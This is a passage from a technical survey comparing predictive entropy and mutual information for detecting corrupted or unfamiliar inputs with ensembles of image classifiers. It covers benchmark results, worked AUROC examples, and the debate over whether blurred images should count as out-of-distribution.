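| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.104 | 0.219 | 0.033 | 0.089 |
| A 16 × 16 square cut out | 0.165 | 0.271 | 0.053 | 0.111 |
| Darkening by 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Small blur, 5 pixels wide | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| Contrast doubled | 0.602 | 0.499 | 0.213 | 0.209 |
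| Brightening by 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.455 | 0.238 | 0.210 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.3$ | 0.650 | 0.480 | 0.252 | 0.222 |
| Medium blur, 9 pixels wide | 0.707 | 0.365 | 0.263 | 0.178 |
| Large blur, 11 pixels wide | 0.752 | 0.334 | 0.288 | 0.173 |

Heavy blur raised predictive entropy about tenfold and mutual information about twelvefold. But predictive entropy reached only a third of its maximum for ten classes, and the ensemble's top class still had an average probability of 0.69. Brightening the images affected the scores nearly as much as noise did, so the scores respond to overall brightness as well as fine detail.

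MI made up 31% to 39% of PE in every row, including the one for clean images. The corruptions therefore raised both parts of PE, the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, in roughly the same proportion.

The order of the rows depends on the chosen corruption strengths. Weaker blur or stronger noise could have put noise at the bottom of the table. The comparison also leaves out accuracy, so it does not show whether uncertainty and errors rose together.

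Anumasa and colleagues used these measurements to choose the images on which to train their output heads to disagree. They preferred blur to noise because blur keeps the layout and the main areas of colour. They trained with blur windows of 5, 7, 9 or 11 pixels, which include all three strengths in the table, so blur was no longer an independent test of those heads. It was still an independent test for the measurements in the table, which come from ordinary networks that had not trained on blur.

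A smaller experiment found a similar rise with another kind of network. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, added Gaussian noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves, either healthy or with one of two diseases. They ran a network with dropout 50 times on each photograph and used the variance of its probabilities as the score. The average score rose at each of six steps as $\sigma$ increased from 0 to 0.2.

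Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty can be used to detect unreliable explanations of a network's decisions. They compared maps of the pixels that influenced the decision before and after adding noise. The maps became less similar as the average uncertainty rose, with a rank correlation of −1.0. This correlation comes from only seven pairs of averages, one for each noise level. It would be the same even if noise made the network more certain about many individual leaves, as long as the average uncertainty kept rising.

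### Why a rising average is weaker evidence than a high AUROC

An average can rise because a few inputs change a lot. Suppose 100 clean images all score 0.1, and noise raises ten of them to 1.1 while leaving the rest unchanged. The average doubles to 0.2, but 90 of the noisy images still have the same score as the clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

Even if every image's score rises, the rise may be small compared with the differences between images. Suppose the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, and those of corrupted images another with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$. Pick one image at random from each group and subtract the clean score from the corrupted one. The difference is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2$. The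 AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. In the next table, corruption always raises the mean score from 0.50 to 0.65. Only the spread changes, and it is the same for both groups. The last column uses a threshold that flags 5% of clean images.

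| Standard deviation of each group | AUROC | Corrupted images caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 91% |
| 0.10 | 0.86 | 44% |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 19% |

A graph of the average scores would look the same in all three cases, but the first detector is very good and the third misses four out of five corrupted images.

Applying the same formula to the means and standard deviations of PE in the satellite measurements gives rough AUROC estimates of about 0.96 for large blur, 0.87 for noise, 0.86 for small blur, 0.61 for the cut-out square and 0.54 for rotation. Noise raised the average PE noticeably more than small blur did, but its scores also varied more, so the two estimates are almost equal. The true AUROCs could be quite different, because the clean scores are far from normal. Their standard deviation is more than twice their mean, and entropy cannot be negative, so most clean images must score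 close to 0 while a few score much higher.

A rise in the average score is much more useful for monitoring many images at once than for judging a single image. In the worst case in the table, if the images are independent, the average score of 25 images has a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for a single image. Averages from corrupted batches would then exceed those from clean batches more than 99% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) applies softmax entropy to this kind of problem. It calibrates its test on at most 50 clean CIFAR-10 images, then runs it on a stream of 5,000 corrupted ones to detect whether the stream as a whole has changed.

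### How well scores separate individual inputs

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) reports how well several scores distinguish CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, averaged over 19 corruption types. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that are corrupted, and recall is the share of corrupted images that the detector flags. An uninformative score has an AUPR equal to the share of corrupted images in the test, which is 50% if the two groups are the same size.

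| AUPR by severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest softmax probability | 56.4% | 61.9% | 65.9% | 69.9% | 75.0% |
| The paper's new method | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 74.3% | 79.7% |

Detection improves steadily with severity, but at severity 1 it is only slightly better than guessing, with none of the seven methods compared exceeding 59.0%. These scores measure aleatoric uncertainty, not the PE or MI of an ensemble, so an ensemble might do better. Still, given these results, a rise in average uncertainty from severity 1 onwards probably doesn't mean that a detector can pick out mildly corrupted images.

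Saran and colleagues found a huge rise in uncertainty on corrupted inputs but only moderate separation from clean ones. They compared an ensemble of ten networks against dropout and variational inference, each run 100 times per sequence, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Their main score was again the standard deviation of the predicted probability.

Training and testing on simulated DNA without motifs, the short patterns that proteins recognise, raised the median score by a factor of about 130 to 1,000 for every protein, with every method. The researchers treat this as a check that their measurement responds when the useful information is missing.

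In a second test, Saran and colleagues left the sequences intact but swapped half the training labels for two of the six proteins. With dropout, the median score rose about 70-fold for those two proteins and about threefold for the other four. The ensemble was less selective, with rises of about 28-fold and 12-fold. MI also rose for the mislabelled proteins. Wrong labels are noise in the data, which in theory should raise expected entropy and not disagreement. A rise in MI therefore does not always mean that the inputs are unfamiliar. Saran and colleagues suggest that the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

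Their coronavirus test used naturally unfamiliar inputs rather than corrupted ones, but it illustrates the difference between a rise in uncertainty and a clear separation from familiar inputs. The last column uses the threshold that 5% of human test sequences exceed.

| | Median score, human | Median score, viral | AUROC | Viral pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.00001 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 41% |
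| Variational inference | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 35% |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 26% |

The median score rose about 75-fold for the ensemble and 12,000-fold for dropout, yet every method missed more than half of the viral pieces. The typical viral piece therefore scored below the threshold, and more than one human sequence in 20 scored higher than that piece. These uncertain human sequences don't show up in the median, but they determine where the threshold has to be. Variational inference had the highest viral median but was not the best at ranking the sequences.

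Turkoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern for photographs of new classes. With their compact ensemble, average predictive entropy tripled from 0.578 on CIFAR-100 images to 1.728 on CIFAR-10 images, which the networks had not trained on. The AUROC was 83.9% and the FPR95 56.5%.

### Discarding the most uncertain images

A score can be useful on corrupted images without identifying them as corrupted, if it shows which predictions are likely to be wrong. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, studies a relative of MI called Bregman information. *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) had already applied this older quantity to the uncertainty of classifiers. For a convex function $\varphi$ and member outputs $z_1, \dots, z_M$ with average $\bar z$, it is

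$$\text{BI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \varphi(z_m) - \varphi(\bar z)$$

This quantity is zero if all members agree. If the outputs are single numbers and $\varphi$ squares them, it is the ordinary variance. If they are class probabilities and $\varphi$ is negative entropy, it equals MI. For classifiers, the usual version takes the logits and sets $\varphi(z) = \ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$.

Bregman information is computed from logits, which makes it more sensitive than MI to disagreement between very confident members. If two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), their MI is 0.637 and their Bregman information is 1.61. If they instead predict (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999), MI rises only to 0.692, just below its limit of ln 2, while Bregman information rises to 3.91.

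Gruber tested the score with ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, discarding the images with the highest scores and measuring accuracy on the rest. Gruber reports a substantial improvement over discarding images by ordinary confidence. This is good evidence that disagreement helps find errors on corrupted images, but it doesn't test corruption detection, because an ideal filter would keep every corrupted image that the ensemble classifies correctly.

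The 2022 paper also used simple artificial data to map where the score is high. For a neural network, the score rose with distance from the training data, but mainly along the boundary between classes. A corruption that moves an image away from that boundary may therefore leave the score low.

### Vision-language models

*Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The images had noise, blur or compression at five severities, and the models had to give a confidence level with each answer. As a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto became more corrupted, the answers went from the name of the bridge to just the city, and eventually to Lake Como. Stated confidence fell as the corruption increased, but it remained too high.

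A model's stated confidence may differ from the probabilities it computes internally. The 2025 experiments could not compare the two because the companies did not provide those probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared them in two small models with public weights. On degraded images, the internal probability of the answer distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while stated confidence did no better than chance.

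Both papers measure a single model's confidence in its answer, not predictive entropy or mutual information. The AUROC of 0.99 measures how well confidence separates wrong answers from right ones, not corrupted images from clean ones. A model could reach 0.99 by having low confidence only when it is wrong, even if its confidence did not indicate whether an image was blurred.

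## Which of the two scores detects unfamiliar inputs better?

Neither score is better in every comparison. The argument for mutual information (MI) is stronger, because predictive entropy also rises on familiar inputs whose label is unclear. But on common benchmarks, predictive entropy often detects unfamiliar inputs as well as MI does, and sometimes far better. The result seems to depend largely on how the ensemble members are obtained and how ambiguous the familiar data are.

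### Ambiguous but familiar inputs

Like the digit that could be a 1 or a 7, an image of thinly wooded grassland that could be forest or pasture has a high PE even if the training set contained many like it. A detector based on PE then wrongly flags the image as unfamiliar, while MI stays low as long as the members all split the probability between the two labels in a similar way.

How much ambiguous ID images hurt PE depends on how common they are. In an extreme case, a share $a$ of the ID inputs is so ambiguous that their PE exceeds that of every OOD input, while all other ID inputs score below every OOD input. The AUROC of PE is then $1 - a$. If 1% of the ID inputs are ambiguous, the AUROC is 99% and hardly anyone would notice a problem, but if half are, it drops to 50%, which is no better than chance.

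Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They drew points from three round Gaussian clouds, one for each class, with centres equally far apart. When the clouds were narrow enough not to overlap, a small network's entropy was low around the training data and high elsewhere, as a detector needs. They then made the clouds four times as wide, so the classes overlapped heavily. Entropy was now high both where the clouds overlapped and far from all the data, so no threshold could separate the two regions.

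Differential entropy, not MI, told ambiguous inputs apart from unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales trained a "Prior Network", which outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of one set of them. For an ambiguous input this distribution should be narrow and centred on equal probabilities, and for an unfamiliar input it should be spread over all possible probabilities. Its differential entropy, a measure of that spread, stayed low across the whole training region and rose outside it. But a Prior Network has to train on examples of unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, which an ensemble doesn't need. The experiment is good evidence against PE, but it doesn't show how well an ensemble's MI would have done.

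Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) made the case for MI more directly in *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, using a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Half of it is ordinary handwritten digits, and the other half is artificial digits that a generative model produced by blending two real ones. The blends belong to the training distribution but have several plausible labels. For example, one might pass for either a 4 or a 9. PE is high both on these blends and on pictures of clothing, whereas an ensemble's MI separates the two groups much better. The dataset favours MI somewhat, because its makers used an ensemble's MI to discard blends that looked like no digit at all.

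Standard benchmarks contain few images like these. Malinin and Gales say the classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are all distinct, and the ordinary network in their comparison misclassified only 0.4% of the MNIST digits. They say this is why more refined measures seemed to offer little benefit over plain entropy. To test this explanation, they added very strong Gaussian noise to the MNIST training and test images and used characters from other alphabets (the Omniglot dataset) as OOD inputs. The noise makes digits hard to read but not OOD, because it is also in the training data.

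| AUROC, MNIST against Omniglot | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| PE, Monte Carlo dropout | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| MI, Monte Carlo dropout | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Differential entropy, Prior Network | 100.0% | 99.8% |

MI lost far less than PE, as the ambiguity argument predicts, but it still lost 20 points, and Malinin and Gales count both scores as failures. When they computed MI from the Prior Network's own distribution, its AUROC under noise was 22.3%, well below chance. So subtracting expected entropy isn't enough to keep ambiguity from lowering a score's AUROC; the members, or whatever takes their place, must also make similar predictions on the ambiguous inputs.

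### When predictive entropy wins

In the same study's tests on clean images, predictive entropy usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than mutual information. With dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 90.6% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, compared with 83.7% for mutual information. The gap was smaller for photographs of scenes (90.9% and 89.3%) and for another collection of small object photographs (89.2% and 86.9%).

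One reason is that MI leaves out expected entropy, which can be a useful signal. For example, a photograph of a cat may make each member of a land-cover ensemble less sure, as well as making the members disagree. Suppose MI and expected entropy are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and MI is one standard deviation higher on OOD inputs. MI alone then has an AUROC of 0.76. If expected entropy also rises by one standard deviation, their sum, PE, has an AUROC of 0.84. If expected entropy doesn't rise at all, it only adds noise, and the AUROC of PE drops to 0.69. Real scores are neither normal nor independent, but including expected entropy can still help or hurt detection in the same way.

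The most lopsided result comes from Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained networks by variational inference on at most 5,000 images and drew 500 members from each. When trained on 5,000 images, the networks correctly classified 97.9% of MNIST digits and 88.0% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Familiar data (training images) | Unfamiliar data | AUROC of PE | AUROC of MI |
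|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (500) | FashionMNIST | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| MNIST (500) | Omniglot | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| MNIST (500) | Japanese characters | 75.3% | 86.1% |
| MNIST (5,000) | FashionMNIST | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| MNIST (5,000) | Omniglot | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| MNIST (5,000) | Japanese characters | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (5,000) | House numbers | 91.1% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (5,000) | CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 78.4% |
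| CIFAR-10 (5,000) | Places365, scenes | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (5,000) | Textures | 96.9% | 56.4% |

With 5,000 digits, the two scores detect unfamiliar inputs about equally well. On CIFAR-10, predictive entropy does better on every test set, and mutual information is little better than chance on textures.

In that last failure, the FPR95 and AUROC together imply that the members disagreed more about many ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures than about most of the textures. Raina and Schmah treat OOD inputs as positive, and at the threshold that catches 95% of the textures, MI wrongly flags 55% of the familiar pictures. An uninformative score would flag 95% of them. The other 45% of the familiar pictures therefore have a lower MI than nearly all the textures. But the AUROC is only 56%, so when the textures are compared with the remaining familiar pictures, the texture must have the higher MI only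 21% to 25% of the time. This is worse than an uninformative score, which would give 50%.

### What explains the difference?

Raina and Schmah attribute the difference between the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results to the prior. For MNIST they used a mixture of two Gaussians, and for CIFAR-10 a single Gaussian for each weight, based on a network pretrained on ImageNet. They suggest that a flexible prior with several peaks lets MI capture more of the uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak. Both Gaussians in the mixture are centred on zero, so that prior also has only one peak. The two experiments also differ in the network, the pretraining and the images, any of which could explain the different results.

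Pretraining seems at least as likely a cause. The CIFAR-10 members all start from one pretrained network, and the setting that controls their initial spread was 0.01, about 1% of each weight's size. Members that start so close together may never differ in the ways separately trained networks do. Their disagreement would then depend on how sensitive a prediction is to tiny changes in the weights, and that sensitivity isn't necessarily greatest on unfamiliar images.

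Neither training set size nor the ambiguity argument explains the gap between the two halves of the table. The training sets were the same size for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks made more errors, so they were probably uncertain about more of the familiar images, which should have hurt PE. Training set size also has no consistent effect within MNIST. With 500 digits, MI was 11 points ahead on Japanese characters but 5 points behind on Omniglot, and with 5,000 digits both gaps had almost disappeared.

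A better test varies the source of the members and keeps most other things the same. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, using ImageNet and versions of EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers. They used difficult photographs from ImageNet-O, which shows objects outside the 1,000 familiar classes, and ImageNet-A, which shows familiar classes in images that classifiers tend to get wrong.

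| Source of members | ImageNet-O, PE | ImageNet-O, MI | ImageNet-A, PE | ImageNet-A, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.9% | 67.5% | 67.7% | 78.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 63.1% | 68.2% | 79.5% | 82.9% |
| Ensemble of different pretrained networks | 70.3% | 71.7% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| Ensemble of last layers only | 60.0% | 56.1% | 81.9% | 69.4% |

MI did better than PE with three of the sources, though only slightly with the ensemble of full networks. With members that differ only in their last layer, MI trailed PE by 4 points on ImageNet-O and by 12 on ImageNet-A. Such members share all their features and tend to agree, as the satellite study's output heads did before the researchers rewarded disagreement. This affects PE less because PE also includes the uncertainty that the members have in common.

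The source of the members can't fully explain these results, since dropout favoured PE on CIFAR-10 and MI on ImageNet. The choice of images probably matters too, because the ImageNet test differs from the CIFAR-10 one in two ways that would favour MI. First, ImageNet-O consists of photographs that an ordinary network had confidently assigned to a familiar class. This excludes many of the images PE would have detected, which may explain PE's low AUROC. Second, many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, such as closely related dog breeds, so it has more ambiguous familiar images than CIFAR-10 does.

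A small experiment by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, helps explain why the source matters so much. They trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, almost all the added uncertainty appeared as MI. With a deep ensemble, both MI and expected entropy rose. Dropping expected entropy therefore discards part of the signal from the ensemble but almost none from the Laplace approximation.

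The Laplace approximation had the opposite weakness on ambiguous shapes. As the rectangles became closer to square, expected entropy should have risen, and with the ensemble it roughly did. With the Laplace approximation, most of the increase was in MI instead. A detector based on that MI would flag ambiguous shapes as unfamiliar, a false alarm that MI is supposed to avoid.

Some recent results that favour MI don't compare it with PE. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, report that MI was the best of three epistemic measures for CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, a deep ensemble or a Laplace approximation. With the ensemble, its AUROC was 86.0% against CIFAR-100 and 87.2% against house numbers. The comparison left out PE because it measures total rather than epistemic uncertainty.

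Turkoglu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The average MI of their compact ensemble was 3.4 times as high on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones, and that of a full deep ensemble was 3.2 times as high. These averages don't show whether MI separates individual images better than PE does.

### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the usual argument for MI, that it measures epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that such a measure ought to have and show that MI lacks several, including being at its maximum when the model has no information.

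Their counterexample has two classes, such as forest and pasture. Let $\theta$ be the true probability that an image like this one has the label "forest". One model has no idea what $\theta$ is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Another is certain that the label is fully determined, so that $\theta$ is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. The average prediction is 50–50 in both cases, so PE is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. For the first model, the expected entropy is

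$$-\int_0^1 \big[\theta \ln \theta + (1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]\, d\theta = \frac{1}{2}$$

For the second model it is 0, because a label with probability 0 or 1 has no entropy.

| What the model believes about $\theta$ | PE | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

MI is only 28% of its maximum for a model with no information, but reaches the maximum for a model that has ruled out all but two values. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that MI measures conflict between the candidate predictions, not ignorance.

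They make a similar objection to expected entropy. The first model's expected entropy is 0.5, although there is no evidence that the labels are random, and every image of this kind might be a forest. The same problem appeared when the researchers increased the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets from 1% to 100% of the available images. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three cases out of four, although collecting more images does not change how random the labels are.

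Schweighofer and colleagues disagree with the counterexample. They imagine a machine with a button that lights up either red or green, always the same colour for a given machine. Before anyone presses the button, the two possible predictions are as different as they could be, and one press would reveal which is right. In their view, epistemic uncertainty about the outcome should be highest at this point, because it depends on how much the predictions of the possible models differ, not on how many models remain possible.

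This is largely a dispute about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean, and a detector can work well even if the dispute isn't resolved. The detector only needs scores that are usually higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. If disagreement or PE has that property, it is useful even if it isn't a pure measure of ignorance. The counterexample still matters in practice, because it shows how MI can miss a strange image. Some members may give forest a probability of 0.3, others 0.5 and others 0.7. Most of the total uncertainty is then expected entropy, so MI stays low. PE would flag the image, which may be part of the reason it does so well on ordinary benchmarks.

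### Other ways to measure disagreement

Schweighofer and colleagues have a different complaint about MI. It compares each member with the average prediction, as if the average were the truth. From a Bayesian point of view, any one of the members could be the true model, and perhaps none of them predicts what the average does. They therefore compare the members with one another:

$$K = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, p_n)$$

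This expected pairwise divergence is never smaller than MI. The difference is the average KL divergence from the mean prediction to each member, whereas MI is the average KL divergence from each member to the mean prediction.

Hofman and colleagues instead generalise MI by changing the penalty for a wrong forecast. Let $L(q, p)$ be the average penalty for predicting $q$ when the labels really follow $p$. They restrict themselves to proper scoring rules, which are penalties that no forecaster can lower on average by reporting something other than their true belief. Epistemic uncertainty is then the penalty a model could expect to avoid by learning which member is right:

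$$\text{EU} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big[L(\bar p, p_m) - L(p_m, p_m)\big]$$

This quantity equals MI under the logarithmic penalty $-\ln q_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Under the squared penalty (the Brier score), it is the average squared difference between the members' predictions and their mean. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong top class and 0 for a right one, it measures only disagreement about which class is most likely.

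The measures react quite differently to the same predictions:

| Member A | Member B | MI | Pairwise divergence | Squared | Top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.102 | 0.220 | 0.080 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.637 | 2.252 | 0.480 | 0.490 |
| (0.9999, 0.0001) | (0.0001, 0.9999) | 0.692 | 4.604 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The top-class measure is 0 in the first row because neither member assigns pasture a higher probability than forest, even though one is much less confident. In experiments by Hofman and colleagues, it was the worst of the three measures for OOD detection, with an AUROC of 76.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.2% for the squared measure and 86.0% for MI. In active learning, however, the top-class measure needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy.

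The pairwise divergence has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between cases in which MI is close to its maximum. On ImageNet it beat MI in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gain was with the ensemble of last layers on ImageNet-A, where its AUROC was 81.3%, compared with 69.4% for MI and 81.9% for PE. The exception was the ensemble of full networks on ImageNet-A, where MI was ahead by one point. However, because the divergence has no limit, one member that gives a class a probability of nearly zero can dominate the score.

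Hofman and colleagues warn against treating MI's good results as universal. They point out that how the familiar and unfamiliar groups separate can depend on whether the shift is covariate or semantic, whether the OOD data is near or far, and whether the changes are synthetic or natural. A ranking of scores therefore depends partly on the test set.

### What corruption does to the comparison

Blurring an image leaves its label correct but may make it impossible to infer that label from the image. Suppose that sharp images of forest and pasture are easy to tell apart and equally common, and that strong blur turns both into the same green smudge. The best possible prediction for a smudge is then 50–50. An ideal classifier that modelled the effects of blur perfectly would therefore have a PE of 0.693 and an MI of 0 on every smudge. The increase in PE would correctly reflect aleatoric uncertainty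 alone.

The same holds for corruptions in general. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the clean image and $X'$ a corrupted copy made without looking at the label, then

$$H(Y \mid X') \ge H(Y \mid X)$$

where each side is the average entropy that remains once an ideal observer has seen the image. Processing an image can't add information about its label. An ideal classifier's average PE can thus only rise or stay the same under noise or blur, while its MI remains 0 throughout. PE would detect heavy blur easily in this setting, and MI wouldn't detect it at all.

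Real members are not ideal, and their behavior depends on whether they have trained on such images. Wimmer and colleagues reduced the resolution of MNIST and CIFAR-10, apparently for training as well as testing, until the images were about 3 × 3 pixels. Expected entropy rose in every case. MI mostly stayed very low, even when accuracy collapsed, though a Laplace approximation on MNIST was again the exception. They had expected some rise in MI, but a low value is correct for OOD detection here, because coarse images should count as familiar for networks trained on them.

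Anumasa and colleagues tested five networks on satellite images. The networks had trained without blur, and under the heaviest blur MI rose about twelvefold and expected entropy almost ninefold. Some of the rise in expected entropy may be correct, since blur hides the difference between some kinds of land cover. But the networks had no blurred examples from which to learn how often a blurred patch is forest, so their expected entropy is at best a guess at the true ambiguity.

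The published means and standard deviations allow a rough comparison of the two scores on these corruptions, using the same normal approximation as before:

| Change to the satellite image | Estimated AUROC of PE | Estimated AUROC of MI |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| A square cut out | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Small blur | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Medium blur | 0.94 | 0.89 |
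| Large blur | 0.96 | 0.92 |

PE detects unfamiliar inputs better than MI in every row, even though MI rose by a larger factor. The scores are far from normally distributed, so an exact calculation could eliminate or reverse differences of a few points. An advantage for PE is still plausible, because the networks classified nearly all the clean images correctly, so few ambiguous familiar images could cause false alarms, and because blur raised both components of PE.

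Whether that lead is an advantage depends on what the detector is for. Someone who wants to catch wrong answers has good reason to prefer total uncertainty, because an unreadable image leads to errors whether or not the members agree about it. Hofman and colleagues prove that it is best to discard predictions in order of expected penalty, highest first. If the members' beliefs are accurate, the expected penalty equals the total uncertainty under that penalty, which is PE when the penalty is logarithmic. Malinin and Gales found the same tendency in practice. In detecting a dropout network's errors on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, PE had an AUROC of 92.0% and MI had 90.4%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive when errors are rare, was 45.5% for PE and 37.6% for MI.

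MI is better than PE for detecting a change in a satellite's camera if the archive already contains many hazy images with uncertain labels, because PE will keep flagging ordinary haze. This holds only if the members have learned to agree about haze but still disagree about whatever the new camera produces. A test on clean benchmark images alone wouldn't check this, so the ID set needs to include familiar hazy images.

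## Should a corrupted input count as out-of-distribution?

Most of the experiments so far treated a blurred satellite image as an input that a detector should flag, but not all researchers agree. The formulas for predictive entropy and mutual information don't determine whether such an image counts as out-of-distribution. Changing that label can move the same detector's AUROC from perfect to no better than chance.

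### Three rules and one set of scores

Researchers label their test images by one of three rules. The any-change rule counts an input as OOD if it differs from the training data in content or appearance, so a blurred image of a forest is OOD even when forest is a training class. The new-class rule counts an input as OOD only if it belongs to none of the training classes, so the detector should accept the blurred image. The error rule requires the detector to reject any input the classifier gets wrong, so it should accept the blurred image only if the classifier still labels it as forest.

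Suppose a test has 100 clean images that all score 0.1, 100 blurred images that score 0.7 and 100 images of new classes that score 0.5. The classifier gets every clean image and half of the blurred ones right.

| Rule | Should accept | Should flag | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | clean | blurred, new classes | 1.0 |
| New class | clean, blurred | new classes | 0.5 |
| Error | clean, 50 blurred | 50 blurred, new classes | 0.72 |

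The detector and its scores are the same in every row. Under the new-class rule, a new-class image outscores every clean image but no blurred one, so the AUROC is 0.5. Under the error rule, the AUROC also depends on the classifier. It would be 1.0 if the classifier got every blurred image wrong and 0.5 if it got them all right. Many benchmarks leave out blurred images. The AUROC would then be 1.0, and the result wouldn't show that the detector gives blurred images higher scores than new-class images.

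In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested corrupted ImageNet photographs together with photographs of new classes, using the largest softmax probability as the score. Averaged over 13 networks, the AUROC was 55.5% under the new-class rule and 80.8% under the error rule.

### Flagging any change

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, applied the any-change rule to drawings instead of blur. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and counted three groups of test images as OOD: sketches of the same classes, photographs of 172 other classes, and sketches of those other classes. They argue that a model generally can't distinguish a new class from a familiar class in a new form, and that a single estimate of whether an input fits the training distribution can handle both.

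Their own detector computes each logit by dividing a class-specific score by a term shared across classes, meant to reflect how familiar the input is.

| AUROC | Largest softmax probability | Hsu and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| Known classes, sketches | 75.5% | 84.5% |
| New classes, sketches | 81.8% | 89.1% |

The new detector improves most on sketches, but it does worse than the simple baseline on photographs of new classes. Someone who wanted the network to recognise sketches would consider the middle row a defect. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the detector would rate a photograph of a new class as more unusual than a sketch of a known class only about 31% of the time.

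Other researchers defend counting corrupted inputs as out-of-distribution on safety grounds. Guille-Escuret and Noël (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, point out that deployed systems receive many kinds of abnormal input. On their benchmark of five kinds of shift, recent detectors were good at finding new classes but inconsistent on the other kinds. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that a detector should catch covariate shifts because they can make a network's output unreliable.

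It is hard to decide how much corruption makes an input out-of-distribution (OOD), and whoever builds the test has to choose a cut-off. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. They ask whether the images at factor 2 should already count as OOD, given that the network still classifies four out of five correctly.

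### Accepting the blurred dog

The new-class rule avoids that cut-off. Yang and colleagues made the rule more demanding in their 2022 paper on full-spectrum detection, which requires the detector to flag new classes while accepting familiar classes whose appearance has changed. They argue that treating a changed appearance as OOD contradicts the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data.

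Zhang and colleagues add two reasons not to count a corrupted input as out-of-distribution. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry picture of a dog unknown. And a system usually withholds its answer when it flags an input, so flagging the blurry picture discards a classification that may well be correct.

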